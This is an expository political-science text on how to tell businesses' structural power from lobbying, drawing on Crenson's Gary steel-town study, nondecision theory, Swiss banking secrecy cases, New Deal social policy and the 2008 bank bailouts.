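An owner who can move a factory may still need to sell in the country he is leaving. Suppose the government in the plant example can keep his goods out after he moves, reducing his foreign earnings from 10 to 7. After the cost of moving, he would have only 5.5 a year, so he would now pay a tax of up to 6.5 to stay.

Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, argues that states and firms depend on each other. The state needs the firm's investment, but the firm's future income depends on access to markets that states regulate. He complains that specialists in domestic politics focus on the state's dependence and describe the American government as a captive of corporate lobbies. Specialists in international politics describe the same government as a colossus that pursues foreign banks across borders. Culpepper sees a good deal of truth in both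 descriptions. The United States could not easily survive the collapse of its largest banks, but those banks make most of their money in the country and need the authorities to leave them alone.

On this view, we have to compare what a government would lose without a particular firm with what the firm would lose without that government's market, law or protection. The comparison matters more if, as Culpepper argues in *Business power in contemporary democracies* (2025), organized business is losing political force and large corporations now act for themselves.

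Governments can also change how easy it is to leave. Hirschman described two responses to mass emigration in the 1950s. East Germany built the Berlin Wall, while Ireland adopted a development plan that attracted foreign capital and created industry. *Structuring Power* (Farrell and Newman, 2015) identifies two methods that apply to firms: extending a country's jurisdiction to activity abroad and reshaping the rules of other countries. Either can leave a firm facing much the same rules after it moves. Businesses can also use such methods to make leaving easier.

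### American pressure on Swiss banks

In the dispute over Swiss banking secrecy, the banks gave way. American clients had used undisclosed Swiss accounts to evade tax. Emmenegger (2015), in *The long arm of justice*, argues that Swiss sovereignty did not protect the banks from American prosecutors, although it seemed to, especially where a bank had no office in the United States. A bank can hardly do international business without trading in dollars, or with other banks that do, and American authorities control access to the dollar system.

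A criminal indictment can destroy a bank before any trial. Emmenegger explains in a blog post that other banks generally consider an indictment sufficient reason to cut their ties. Each leaves because it expects the rest to leave, and the accused bank soon runs out of cash. A bank will therefore agree to a costly settlement once prosecutors show convincingly that they are considering an indictment.

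Wegelin, then the oldest private bank in Switzerland, had no American office. According to Private Banker International, its prominent partner Konrad Hummler sent clients a "farewell, America" note in 2009, urging them to sell their American securities. But prosecutors accused the bank of courting American clients who were leaving UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, after American authorities took action against UBS. Swissinfo reports that in early 2012, a few days before the indictment, Wegelin arranged to sell the rest of its business to the Raiffeisen banking group. Wegelin later pleaded guilty, its partners agreed to pay more than $50m, and the Swiss regulator withdrew its licence.

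Legal Week's *No place left to hide* (2013) blames Wegelin's ruin on a belief, common among Swiss bankers after the UBS case, that local banks without an American presence were safe. Swissinfo adds that Wegelin had complied with Swiss law. Hummler had tried a kind of exit, but selling American securities could not end the bank's dependence on the dollar, and there was no comparable currency system to move to. Few other governments control anything that foreign banks need so badly, so we can infer little from the case about what a smaller country could do.

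American pressure on UBS worked by getting the Swiss government to act. Swiss banks depended on the American financial market, and Switzerland depended on the welfare of its largest banks, according to *Swiss banking secrecy and the problem of international cooperation in tax matters* (Emmenegger 2017). When American authorities threatened to indict UBS, the largest of these banks, during the global financial crisis, Switzerland stopped resisting cooperation on tax, and Swiss authorities ordered the release of UBS client data.

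UBS's importance to the Swiss economy would normally have given the bank power over the Swiss government, but in this case it gave the United States a way to put pressure on that government. UBS did not need to threaten to leave Switzerland, because the danger was that it would collapse, which the bank did not want either.

American prosecutors could ruin Wegelin with little harm to their own country, but the failure of a giant bank could damage the whole financial system. Emmenegger argues that prosecutors learned to manage this risk by keeping other banks informed, so that they would not panic and would keep trading with the accused bank. Large banks that had seemed too important to prosecute then pleaded guilty and survived.

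The legal scholar Brandon Garrett is less impressed by such settlements, arguing that the large sums banks pay may be far below what prosecutors could have demanded, and that some banks have broken the law repeatedly without facing more serious consequences. Prosecutors also charge individuals in only a minority of these cases. Reciprocal dependence would lead us to expect such leniency, because prosecutors who have to keep a bank alive cannot use their most severe penalty.

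## Anticipated reactions and decisions never taken

When a government gives way to business before anyone has made a threat, it leaves much less evidence than the dispute over Swiss banking secrecy, which produced indictments, settlements and guilty pleas. Lindblom and Block both expected governments to give way like this often, so their supporters need evidence about policies that governments never adopted and, in some cases, never discussed.

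### Friedrich's rule

An anticipated reaction is a response that officials foresee and adjust to before it happens. The political scientist Carl Friedrich formulated the "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937 and returned to it in a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963). He thought influence was hard to observe because people subject to it usually change course early and so avoid a visible clash.

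Friedrich's example was the British Foreign Office. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official there, said in private that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich answered that Crowe had forgotten how his colleagues discussed, almost every day, what Parliament and the public would think of their next move. The officials usually guessed right, so they seldom had to change a policy afterward.

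Friedrich drew from this the practical rule that if we can trace a government's reversal of a decision to a particular group, that group probably influences many other decisions in the same field. A state that once repealed a mining tax after a pit closed might be an example, if its legislators have avoided the subject ever since. But we cannot infer from one reversal how many other decisions the group affected. Crowe's single case fits both Friedrich's reading and the simpler view that the Foreign Office seldom had to worry about the public.

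Anticipation can also make a group look stronger than it is. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz imagine a president who sends Congress only the bills he expects it to pass. All of them become law, yet he has shown no power over Congress. Similarly, a business association that requests only the tax cuts a government is ready to grant will get them all, whether or not it has any power over the government.

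### Issues that never reach an official

A nondecision occurs when an issue is kept off the agenda, so that no decision on it is recorded. Bachrach and Baratz developed the idea in reply to Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), which studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by tracing who prevailed in actual decisions. Their first reply, "Two Faces of Power" (1962), argued that people also have power when they can confine politics to questions that do not threaten them. Clarence Stone (2006) describes their position as neither elitist nor pluralist. They did not defend the sociologist Floyd Hunter, who had identified the rulers of Atlanta largely by asking informants who they were.

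In the 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz listed what can keep a grievance from becoming an issue: a community's dominant values, its accepted rules, the existing power relations among its groups and the use of force. They distinguished a grievance that never becomes an issue from a decision not to act. Their example comes from a study of a small American town that the researchers called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but the town's values were rural, it settled every question by unanimous vote, and few of its leaders were professionals. The administrators decided to keep quiet, so nobody asked the town's leaders for a decision and they never made one.

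If councillors in the cannery town discuss a water levy and drop it for fear of a closure, they anticipate a reaction and then decide. But if residents whose wells are running low never ask for a levy, because they assume the council would not dare to upset the cannery, the councillors make no decision and there is nothing about a levy in the minutes.

The residents have anticipated a reaction too, so the terms overlap. A nondecision is an issue's failure to reach the agenda, which can happen because people hold back in anticipation of a reaction but can also have other causes. If only the mayor may put items on the agenda and he dislikes new taxes, the levy will stay off it even if nobody fears the cannery's reaction. For this reason, Pierson's *Goodbye to Pluralism?* treats control of the agenda and anticipated reactions as separate mechanisms.

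Bachrach and Baratz's definition of power does not easily cover a company that says nothing about what it wants. They require a conflict of values in which one side complies because it fears a penalty, and that side must know what the other expects and believe the threat. If a cannery's owner has told nobody what he expects, councillors have to work it out from what they know of his business, and they may get it wrong.

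### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known attempt to study nondecisions systematically. Crenson wanted to know why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. Steven Lukes's *Power* (2005), the second edition of a 1974 essay, summarizes the study at some length.

Crenson began with two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that had similar pollution. In 1949 East Chicago passed an ordinance to control it, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. US Steel had founded Gary in 1906 and still dominated its economy, whereas several steel companies operated in East Chicago. Gary also had a strong party organization, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance.

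In Crenson's account, US Steel influenced the pollution issue in Gary at every stage, though it hardly ever intervened. For years nobody raised the issue, because people expected the company to object and believed it could get its way. When activists did raise it, they could not get the company to take a position. One activist recalled that executives would agree pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. He thought an open fight would have achieved more. The issue finally moved forward largely because the state or federal government might have stepped in, and even then those drafting the rules considered what they thought US Steel would accept.

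Crenson concluded that the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to keep the issue off the political agenda. His conclusion contradicted the pluralist assumption that only people who take part in politics have political power.

US Steel's silence may have been more effective than a demand. Officials who know a firm's terms can try to write a rule that meets them or offer something in exchange, but if they don't know the terms, the only sure way to avoid offending the firm is to do nothing. Silence also gave the activists no statement to attack and no opponent to organize against. None of this shows that US Steel kept quiet on purpose, but Crenson's argument does not depend on that.

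### What the comparison can support

Two cities are too few to separate the effect of a dominant company from that of a strong party, and these two also differed in size, with Gary having more than twice as many people as East Chicago in 1950. Crenson therefore used interviews with political leaders in 51 American cities, collected with help from the National Opinion Research Center. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry stayed silent about it. Strong parties also tended to hold the issue back, apparently because clean air benefits everyone, and a party machine prefers benefits it can give to particular supporters.

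Crenson's survey relied on reputations for power, a method pluralists had criticized Hunter for using. Crenson had a better reason to use it, since a reputation for power is what makes people hold back when they anticipate a reaction. But the leaders he relied on may have called industry powerful partly because they had noticed nobody challenging it over pollution. In that case, the neglect of the issue would have produced industry's reputation rather than resulted from it.

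The date of an ordinance is also an imperfect measure of who won, because companies that expect to escape enforcement have little reason to keep a law from passing. The *Encyclopedia of Chicago* lists northern Lake County, which contains both cities, among the most polluted districts of the metropolitan area in the 1960s, more than a decade after East Chicago passed its ordinance. Smoke drifts across city limits, so this does not prove that East Chicago failed to enforce its law. But firms in the region did try to escape enforcement. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, the acting chief of air pollution control, who was struggling with a smelting plant in the Hammond and Whiting area in 1969. He complained that a company sometimes had only to call a councilman or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation" for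 the pollution rules to go unenforced.

Crenson's comparison is better evidence for the power of a dominant firm than for Lindblom's general argument. East Chicago also depended on steel, so if officials defer to business because they need private investment, its council should have been nearly as timid as Gary's. The difference was probably that a single company in Gary could decide the future of most of the city's industrial jobs. The company could hardly have moved its mills, but it could have invested in plants elsewhere when the mills needed replacing.

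### Three dimensions of power

Lukes arranged these disputes into three "dimensions" of power. In the first, which pluralists studied, one side defeats another in an open conflict over a decision. In the second, which Bachrach and Baratz added, people have grievances but cannot get them onto the agenda. In the third, people have no grievance to raise because others have shaped what they want or what they believe is possible. Lindblom's suspicion that business influences what citizens ask for belongs to this third dimension.

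Lukes placed Crenson's study on the border between the second and third dimensions. Some people in Gary wanted cleaner air and made no progress, but many others never complained, and we do not know whether they were resigned, indifferent or content. Lukes argued that, other things being equal, people would rather not be poisoned, even when they do not say so. He also assumed that cleaning the air need not cost them their jobs, but whether it would was the main question in a steel town. A worker who believed that a pollution law would close the mill and chose the job had a clear preference, and nobody needed to manipulate him into it.

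### The pluralist objection

Nelson Polsby, a pluralist who had studied under Dahl, argued that nondecisions could not serve as evidence of power, because for every event that happens, an infinite number of alternatives do not. Gary had no smoke ordinance in the 1950s, but it also had no municipal opera and no bicycle tax. A researcher who can attribute any such absence to somebody's power can find power anywhere. Polsby was willing to study outcomes that a significant number of residents had wanted and failed to get, but not those that only an outside observer thought they should have wanted.

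Polsby also defended studying open conflict in its own right. In a passage Pierson quotes, he says that a direct conflict comes closest to "an experimental test" of what each side can do. Raymond Wolfinger, another pluralist, raised similar doubts about nondecisions in 1971. Pierson sums up their position as "you can't study what you can't see", and observes that they did not deny that hidden inequalities of power might exist.

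Polsby's experimental test is flawed because people choose whether to enter it. The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi argued that open conflict becomes less likely as the gap in power between two sides grows, because the weaker side expects to lose and to suffer for trying. The conflicts that remain are mostly between opponents who believe they are about equally powerful. *Goodbye to Pluralism?* applies this to Mark Smith's finding that even a united business community had no special success in open conflicts. If reformers bring forward only the proposals they think they can pass, business will lose a fair number of these conflicts even if it is very powerful.

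This explains how Smith's result could be consistent with structural power, but it does not make the result evidence of that power. A united business community that won every open fight would look powerful, but by Korpi's argument, one that won half of them might be powerful too.

### Making an absence observable

Bachrach and Baratz expected the objection that nobody can see a nondecision. They conceded the point, but thought a researcher could see a grievance and the rules and relationships that kept it from becoming an issue. They also expected some readers to object that establishing why people comply with a decision requires reading minds, and answered that courts infer intentions from behaviour. Later research has offered more specific ways to make such inferences.

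A matched comparison shortens Polsby's infinite list of things that did not happen. If one city adopts a policy and a similar city does not, the second city's inaction needs an explanation, which the lack of an opera does not. But cities or states that differ in only one important respect are hard to find. In *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, Szymanski (2025) asks why New Jersey built much stronger controls than Ohio after the Second World War, although Ohio had been a pioneer. Both states were densely populated and heavily industrial, and both worried about keeping their economies competitive. That shared worry cannot easily account for the difference, and Szymanski looks instead to the institutions each state had inherited. A researcher who had studied only Ohio could easily have blamed its weak controls on fear of losing industry.

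Drafts and withdrawn bills can show that officials considered a policy and when they abandoned it. For example, a ministry's first draft of a law might set a strict limit on emissions, a memo might then estimate the job losses at the largest plant, and the next draft might loosen the limit. These documents would record an anticipated reaction even if the plant's owner never contacted the ministry. This method works much less well for true nondecisions, which may leave no draft. For those, the papers of a residents' group or a trade union are likely to be more useful than the government's.

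Interviews can reveal what people never wrote down, and Fairfield has used them in her work on business power in Latin America. But Crowe's answer about public opinion shows how interviews can mislead. He was experienced and had no obvious reason to lie, yet he counted only the time his office had to back down. Researchers who ask officials whether business influenced them may get the same kind of answer. A better question is which options the officials ruled out early and what they expected to happen if they had gone ahead. Officials may also prefer to blame a nervous investor for dropping a policy they never liked, so what they wrote at the time is more reliable than their later accounts.

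Researchers can also use game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, to detect anticipated reactions. A legislature that expects a president to veto a bill will often rewrite it first, so the number of vetoes is a poor measure of the president's influence. Researchers can use a model to predict how bills should change when a president with different views takes office, then check whether they do. Hacker and Pierson have used the same idea to look for shifts in the power of business.

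All of these methods depend on a stated counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the firm had lacked the power in question. The claim that Gary would have controlled pollution without US Steel is too vague, because the city would not have existed without the company. Evidence from East Chicago can support or weaken a more specific claim, that Gary would have passed a pollution ordinance by about 1950 if several companies had shared its steelmaking.

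### A test for one missing policy

Suppose a researcher suspects that a town has no levy on industrial water because of its cannery. She should first show that the levy is reasonable to ask about, because most towns in the region with similar water shortages have one or because residents have petitioned for it. Before she searches the archives, she should also state her counterfactual, which is that the council would have adopted the levy within a few years of neighbouring towns if the town had several medium-sized employers instead of the cannery.

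To check whether the cannery's dominance explains why the town has no water levy, a researcher compares the town with others that have similar size, wealth, water supply and party control, but no dominant employer. If those towns have no levy either, her explanation is doubtful. If they do have one, she looks for signs that people in the cannery town considered a levy and held back because of the cannery. A letter in which a councillor advises residents not to bother would be strong evidence. A legal opinion that the town had no authority to charge for water would count heavily against her explanation, as would proof that its wells had never run low.

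She can also check her explanation against changes over time. The levy should have a better chance after a second large employer arrives, or after the regional government proposes a charge in every town, which would remove the cannery's reason to prefer a neighboring town. Consistent with this, Gary acted when state or federal intervention became likely. If the cannery shrinks to a tenth of its size and still nobody mentions a levy for ten years, she should look for another cause.

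Even strong evidence that the councillors feared a closure would not prove that the cannery would have closed. Bachrach and Baratz suggested a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases where someone gives in and later learns that the other side wanted something else or never meant to impose a penalty.

Such mistakes are easy to make when a closure would be a disaster. Suppose the levy would bring the town 1 million a year, and the cannery's closure would cost it 19 million a year as well as the levy. If *p* is the probability that the levy causes the closure, the town's expected gain in millions a year is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 19 = 1 − 20*p*, so the levy is worth having only if *p* is below 5%. Councillors who put the risk at 10% will drop the levy, even if the owner's accounts would show that the true figure is 2%.

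A council that overestimates the risk that a levy will close the local cannery is unlikely to discover its error, because it never tries the levy. The opposite error is easier to discover, since the cannery may close after the levy passes. Excessive caution can therefore last for decades, especially if the owner sees no reason to correct it. The cannery escapes the levy whether or not the fear is justified. An independent review of the cannery's costs might be enough to persuade a council that has exaggerated the danger to pass the levy, but a council that has judged the danger correctly needs another employer in the town.

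## Telling structural power from lobbying

A councillor's letter can show that a town dropped a water levy for fear of losing its cannery. It may not show whether he saw that risk himself or heard about it from the cannery's lobbyist. The difference matters to anyone who wants to limit business influence, because a ban on lobbying would help only if the warning came from the lobbyist.

### Three errors

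In *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), Hacker and Pierson blame much of the confusion about business power on three errors: merging different mechanisms, misreading preferences, and inferring influence from outcomes that match what business wanted.

Researchers who don't distinguish structural power from lobbying tend to look for lobbyists and conclude that business was weak if they find few. Hacker and Pierson think the two have different effects. Fear of lost investment can rule out a policy or force a problem onto the agenda, but it leaves open what a government does instead, so lobbying usually has more influence on the details of a law. Hacker and Pierson also expect structural power to be weak where firms cannot move, where a policy does not reduce profits, or where it hurts some firms and helps others, but strong in decentralized federations, because capital moves more easily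 between the states of one country than between countries.

Researchers can easily misread preferences because people ask for what they think they can get. Suppose the residents of a town want a water levy of 10 cents per cubic metre and the cannery wants none. By the time the council votes, it is considering only 1 cent or 2 cents, and it chooses 2. A researcher who counts votes will record a defeat for the cannery, even though it has escaped four-fifths of the levy the residents wanted. A researcher can also mistake a defeat for a win, because a business association that expects to lose may endorse the mildest version of a bill it strongly opposes.

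Agreement between business opinion and policy is poor evidence of influence because the policy may have come first. Employers may stop fighting a law they cannot repeal, or get it modified, or find a way to profit from it. Some of the firms it hurt may have closed, leaving the firms it favours to speak for business.

### American social policy before the New Deal

Hacker and Pierson tested their approach on the early American welfare state. Before 1929 the federal government left social policy almost entirely to the states, while goods, workers and money moved freely between them. A state that taxed its employers to pay for unemployment insurance therefore risked losing them to a neighbouring state.

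The reforms that passed were mostly ones that employers wanted or could easily accept. Accident compensation spread quickly after 1910 because employers disliked unpredictable lawsuits. A 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers found 95% support for automatic compensation. But no state adopted health, unemployment or old-age insurance before 1929. Six states had pension laws for the destitute elderly, but these let each county decide whether to pay, and only about 1,000 people nationwide received a pension.

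Lobbying could also explain this pattern. Employers fought many of these bills, and the industrial states, which had the most to lose from competition, presumably also had the best-organized employers. Of the fifteen states that passed minimum wages for women, only Massachusetts was in the industrial Midwest and Northeast, and it relied on publicity to enforce its law. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, whom Hacker and Pierson criticize for emphasizing political institutions, found that business organizations, and usually trade unions too, opposed these bills in the industrial states.

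Some of their other evidence is harder to explain by lobbying. State and local governments spent about nine times as much on roads and schools in 1927 as in 1902, but only about four times as much on public welfare. So these governments were willing to spend, especially on things that attract investment. When industrial states did legislate, they often exempted the industries most exposed to competition from other states.

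The strongest evidence of structural power is that reformers and officials kept trying to get several states to act together. They drafted model laws for all of them to adopt and negotiated agreements between states, even though these efforts were unlikely to succeed. Legislators would have no reason to care what a neighbouring state did if they were simply obeying a lobbyist, but they would care a great deal if they feared losing factories to it.

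### The New Deal and Swenson's reply

By 1933 a third of American workers had no job. Private investment had already collapsed, so, as Block argued, officials had less to lose by upsetting business. Hacker and Pierson put more weight on social policy moving from the states to Washington. An employer could escape a law in Ohio by moving to Georgia, but a federal law applied in both.

Business lost instrumental power in the same years. Its Republican allies shrank to small minorities in Congress, while unions, the unemployed and a mass movement for old-age pensions pressured the Democrats. Because both kinds of power fell together, we cannot tell from the Social Security Act of 1935 how much each had mattered.

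The act created national old-age insurance and a system of state unemployment insurance under federal rules, financed by payroll taxes. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, one of the few executives who cooperated with the administration, estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured anything like it. Even those who cooperated often did so reluctantly. In October 1934 Robert Lund, the chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, privately told other employers that the executives advising the government were inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in".

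Employers who sat on the government's advisory council wanted workers to contribute to unemployment insurance, but the officials drafting the bill refused. Insurers and employers also lobbied to exempt firms with their own pension plans. The Senate approved the exemption, but gave way when Roosevelt and the House opposed it.

Business kept some influence. According to Hacker and Pierson, officials phased in the payroll tax over three years partly because they worried about alarming investors. Southern employers gained much more through the senior Democrats who represented them in Congress. The final act left out farm and domestic workers, and with them three-fifths of black Americans. Southern politicians used instrumental power to secure this exclusion, partly to protect the low wages that made the region attractive to firms that could move.

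Employers later became friendlier to the act. A *Fortune* survey in 1939 found that only 17.3% of executives wanted to repeal Social Security, although most wanted to change it. Many firms redesigned their own pensions so that the public pension covered part of the cost. By 1950 business put up little organized opposition to extending the programme. A historian who began with the records of 1950 could easily conclude that business had wanted the programme from the start.

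The political scientist Peter Swenson thinks reformers foresaw this support. As Hacker and Pierson describe his view, the drafters designed the act so that large parts of business would later accept it. That would also be an anticipated reaction, but officials would have adjusted their plans to win approval rather than to avoid a fall in investment. Swenson's best evidence is a warning by Edwin Witte, the act's chief architect, that violent opposition from either management or labour would probably "mean trouble hereafter". But in the same statement Witte said Congress would very probably pass unemployment insurance even if no employer supported it.

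Swenson (2004), in *Varieties of Capitalist Interests*, added a comparison with Sweden. The United States passed its landmark laws in the 1930s without a strong labour movement behind them, while Sweden, which had the strongest in the world, passed important social insurance laws only in the following two decades. This is a problem for theories that explain welfare states mainly by the strength of labour. It is less of a problem for Hacker and Pierson, who attribute the American timing to the Depression and the shift to Washington.

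Swenson's (2005) rejoinder to Hacker and Pierson, *Yes, and Comparative Analysis Too*, describes Henry Axel Bueck, the chief executive of Germany's most powerful industrialists' association. Bueck supported Bismarck's social insurance laws in the 1880s and about 20 years later praised them as a work of civilization. Since he had backed them from the start, his praise cannot have been mere adaptation to laws already in place. His case shows that employers can sincerely want social insurance, but it is weak evidence about American employers in 1935, for whom the testimony of Folsom and Lund is better evidence. Hacker and Pierson have the stronger case on who wanted the act. Swenson's stronger claim is that its drafters thought about how business would respond, which Hacker and Pierson do not deny.

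### What officials expect

The American states feared losing investment, but such fears can be mistaken. Tasha Fairfield's *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America*, a study of tax reform in Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, allows for this by defining structural power in terms of what policymakers expect. Business has structural power over a reform when policymakers expect the reform to reduce investment or cause capital flight, and so may rule it out. Their expectation depends partly on how mobile capital is and what incentives the reform creates. If they expect no harm, structural power is weak or irrelevant to their decision, whatever investors might actually do.

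Capital mobility alone is a poor measure of structural power, as Argentina shows. Capital could leave the country easily in the 1990s, yet the government raised the corporate tax rate from 20% to 35%. Revenue from direct taxes, such as those on income and profits, grew from less than 2% of GDP in 1992 to almost 6% in 2005. Chile's corporate rate was still 17% in 2009. Fairfield attributes much of the difference between the two countries to instrumental power, because Chilean business was united and had close ties to right-wing parties, while Argentine business was fragmented.

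Argentina's government raised taxes on agricultural exports repeatedly between 2001 and 2007, but had to revoke another increase in 2008 after sustained protests by producers. Farmers cannot take their land abroad, as Adam Smith observed of landowners, but they can protest, which is political action and so counts as instrumental power.

Chile finally attempted a large tax reform in 2014, when its new president, Michelle Bachelet, proposed higher taxes on the wealthy, partly to pay for education reform. Mass protests by students and other groups in 2011 and 2012 had put inequality and education on the national agenda. According to *Structural Power in Latin America* (Fairfield 2016), business owners in the richest 1% received at least 22% of national income but paid an average effective tax rate of about 15%.

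Business warned that investment would fall and unemployment would rise, and the government gave way on core parts of the bill. One student leader complained that if there was a slowdown, it would be because the same businesses had stopped investing. Fairfield thinks the protests made a reform possible by breaking an implicit business veto over tax policy. But nobody organized similar protests for the bill during the negotiations, which left room for business to win concessions. She attributes those concessions largely to structural power.

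The business warnings make this conclusion less certain. Fairfield points out that lobbying and media campaigns can make officials worry about investment when they had expected no harm. Officials know that businesses routinely predict disaster when taxes rise, and they are more likely to believe such warnings from people they know well or whose expertise they respect. If a minister in Chile began to fear for investment only after hearing such a warning, then lobbying produced the fear, and without the lobbying he might have kept the original bill.

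### Why American banks accepted terms that HSBC refused

The bank rescues of 2008 offer a cleaner comparison, because two governments attempted similar rescues within days of each other. In October the American Treasury bought shares in nine large banks at once, including some that said they did not need the money. Critics took this as evidence that Wall Street controlled the government. Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural power and bank bailouts*, read it as a sign of the banks' weakness, because even healthy American banks depended on the American market for their future income and so could not defy their regulators.

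In Britain one bank, HSBC, blocked the government's preferred plan. *The economic footprint of its banks helped the US*, an LSE summary of the research, explains that HSBC depended less on the British market than the large American banks did on theirs. HSBC could therefore risk annoying the British authorities, while an American bank that annoyed its own would still have had to deal with them.

The terms mattered to taxpayers because a government that buys into strong banks as well as weak ones can share in the profits when they recover. If strong banks can refuse, the government is left with the weakest. The American government got some of the profits for the public.

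Reciprocal dependence explains this difference better than lobbying does. American banks were experienced at lobbying, and ranking banks by their political connections would not obviously have identified HSBC as the one able to refuse. But the comparison covers only a small number of banks in an emergency, and it concerns the terms of a rescue, not whether either government could have let its largest banks fail.

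Woll (2016) also finds that differences in lobbying cannot explain why bailouts varied between countries. In her account, the financial industry did best when it was disorganized and did not act together, because the government then had to pay to stabilize the economy alone. Ministers can ask an organized industry to contribute. If she is right, being organized can cost an industry money in a crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if lobbying were the source of its power.

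### The Australian mining tax

In May 2010 Kevin Rudd's Labor government in Australia announced a 40% tax on mining profits above a normal return. The government would also have borne 40% of a project's losses, so in principle the tax resembled those that Przeworski and Wallerstein had shown could leave investment unchanged.

The mining companies warned that they would shelve projects, and they spent about A$22 million on a national advertising campaign against the tax. In June, Labor replaced Rudd with Julia Gillard, who quickly agreed on a milder tax with the three largest companies. The miners' opposition was not the only cause of Rudd's fall, since he had other troubles by then, including a damaging retreat on climate policy.

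Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor use this as their main example in *The Structural Power of Business and the Power of Ideas* (2014). They argue that the power of a threat to investment depends on what the people it is meant to influence believe about the economy. Companies cannot move an ore deposit, but they can open their next mine in another country, and people who knew the industry disagreed about how likely that was.

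Culpepper and Reinke put more weight on each side's position, such as HSBC's large business outside Britain. A post on Duck of Minerva finds both approaches incomplete. It says Bell and Hindmoor emphasize people and their ideas so much that economic structures have no causal power of their own, while Culpepper and Reinke pay little attention to people or ideas.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate what happens before a policy from what happens after it. Beforehand, officials' beliefs determine whether they retreat, so a government that believes an empty threat will back down. Afterwards, those beliefs cannot keep an unprofitable mine open, and a government that dismissed a real threat will lose the investment. The remaining disagreement is about how closely officials' beliefs follow the facts. Their beliefs are probably more accurate when governments have seen many similar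 taxes in operation than when they are trying a new one.

The mining tax is also a poor example of pure structural power. The companies aimed their advertisements at voters, and Labor may have retreated because it feared losing an election rather than losing mines. Those two fears can be hard to separate, since voters who believed the advertisements were worried about mining jobs. But the companies would have had little reason to spend A$22 million on them if they could have relied on the government to see the danger for itself.

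### Quiet and noisy politics

Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers another way to predict when business wins. Politics is quiet when most voters ignore an issue, such as the rules for corporate takeovers, and noisy when many pay attention. In quiet politics, business can rely on its expertise, its contacts and officials' habit of leaving technical questions to committees that may include managers. Noisy politics weakens these advantages because politicians have to worry about what voters think.

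*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) reports that Swiss business was largely united against popular initiatives on immigration and executive pay, and lost both votes. But business can still win when an issue draws intense public attention. When the Swiss voted on an inheritance tax, business associations persuaded much of the press and the public that it would kill small and medium-sized firms, and the tax failed. In Chile, a 2004 proposal for a royalty on copper failed despite intense public attention, and Fairfield lists it among the cases that theories based on public attention do not explain.

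The distinction between quiet and noisy politics is separate from the one between structural and instrumental power. Most of the advantages Culpepper finds in quiet politics are instrumental, since they depend on access and expertise. Fear of a plant closure can influence officials when the public isn't paying attention, but also millions of voters during a referendum campaign. Voters who demand a tax may change their minds if they expect to lose their jobs because of it. Drawing public attention to an issue is therefore a better remedy for lobbying than for structural power.

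In Hungary, two equally large German companies could receive very different treatment if one was a bank and the other a carmaker. After the financial crisis, when many voters resented foreign banks, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on them but continued to make deals with German carmakers. Culpepper, drawing on research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan, attributes the difference to the carmakers' central place in Hungary's plans for growth.

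### What statistical studies can detect

Case studies let researchers follow a single decision closely, but critics can always object that the researchers chose the case because it fitted their argument. Large statistical studies avoid this objection by covering hundreds of decisions. But most of them measure what people said they wanted, so they detect instrumental power, such as lobbying, much better than structural power.

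In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith found that business had no special success when it was united. He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify issues that united business between 1953 and 1996. Congress's decisions on these issues depended heavily on public opinion and elections. Issues that unite business also tend to attract public attention, so his result fits the idea of noisy politics.

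In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied a broader set of issues, using 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in federal policy from 1981 to 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each change within four years, then compared the outcomes with the views of people on middle incomes, the views of people near the top tenth by income, and the positions of major interest groups. The chance of adoption rose from 18% when only a fifth of the affluent supported a change to 45% when four-fifths did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the affluent and the interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

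Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%. This makes the United States look much less like an oligarchy, although a narrow lead could still matter on the most important questions.

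We can't learn much about structural power from these numbers. Pollsters and the Chamber both respond to proposals that somebody has already made, so policies that officials ruled out early are less likely to appear in the data. And if a government rejects a tax because it fears capital flight, the data will show that the affluent got what they wanted, but not why.

Measuring business power by lobbying can even give the wrong answer. Hacker and Pierson observe that business has little need to lobby where its structural power is great enough. Suppose that in ten towns a dominant cannery spends nothing on lobbying and no council dares to propose a levy, while in ten others a small cannery spends $50,000 and defeats the levy half the time. A researcher who compared spending with results would find that the canneries that spent nothing did better, and might conclude that lobbying backfires, when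 in fact those canneries were powerful enough not to need it.

A statistical test of structural power has to measure the government's dependence on investment, as Swank did when he compared changes in investment with later changes in taxes. A better test would also compare governments whose employers spend similar amounts on politics but differ in how easily they can leave. The American states before 1929 come close, but nobody has a reliable measure of how much their employers lobbied.

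Such a test can still miss an influence that is the same everywhere. If every government in a market economy avoids policies that would badly frighten investors, comparing those governments will not reveal that influence. Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without Structure*, therefore criticizes recent research for concentrating on differences and argues that scholars should also explain what capitalist countries have in common. This is a fair warning, but a common pattern does not show what caused it. Countries with similar economies may share a policy because investors constrain them all, because they copied one another, or because the policy works.

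### Signs of each kind of power

In most cases a researcher will find signs of both structural power and lobbying, so the signs in the table are more useful together than separately. The second row needs particular care because an official's estimate of lost jobs may have come from the company.

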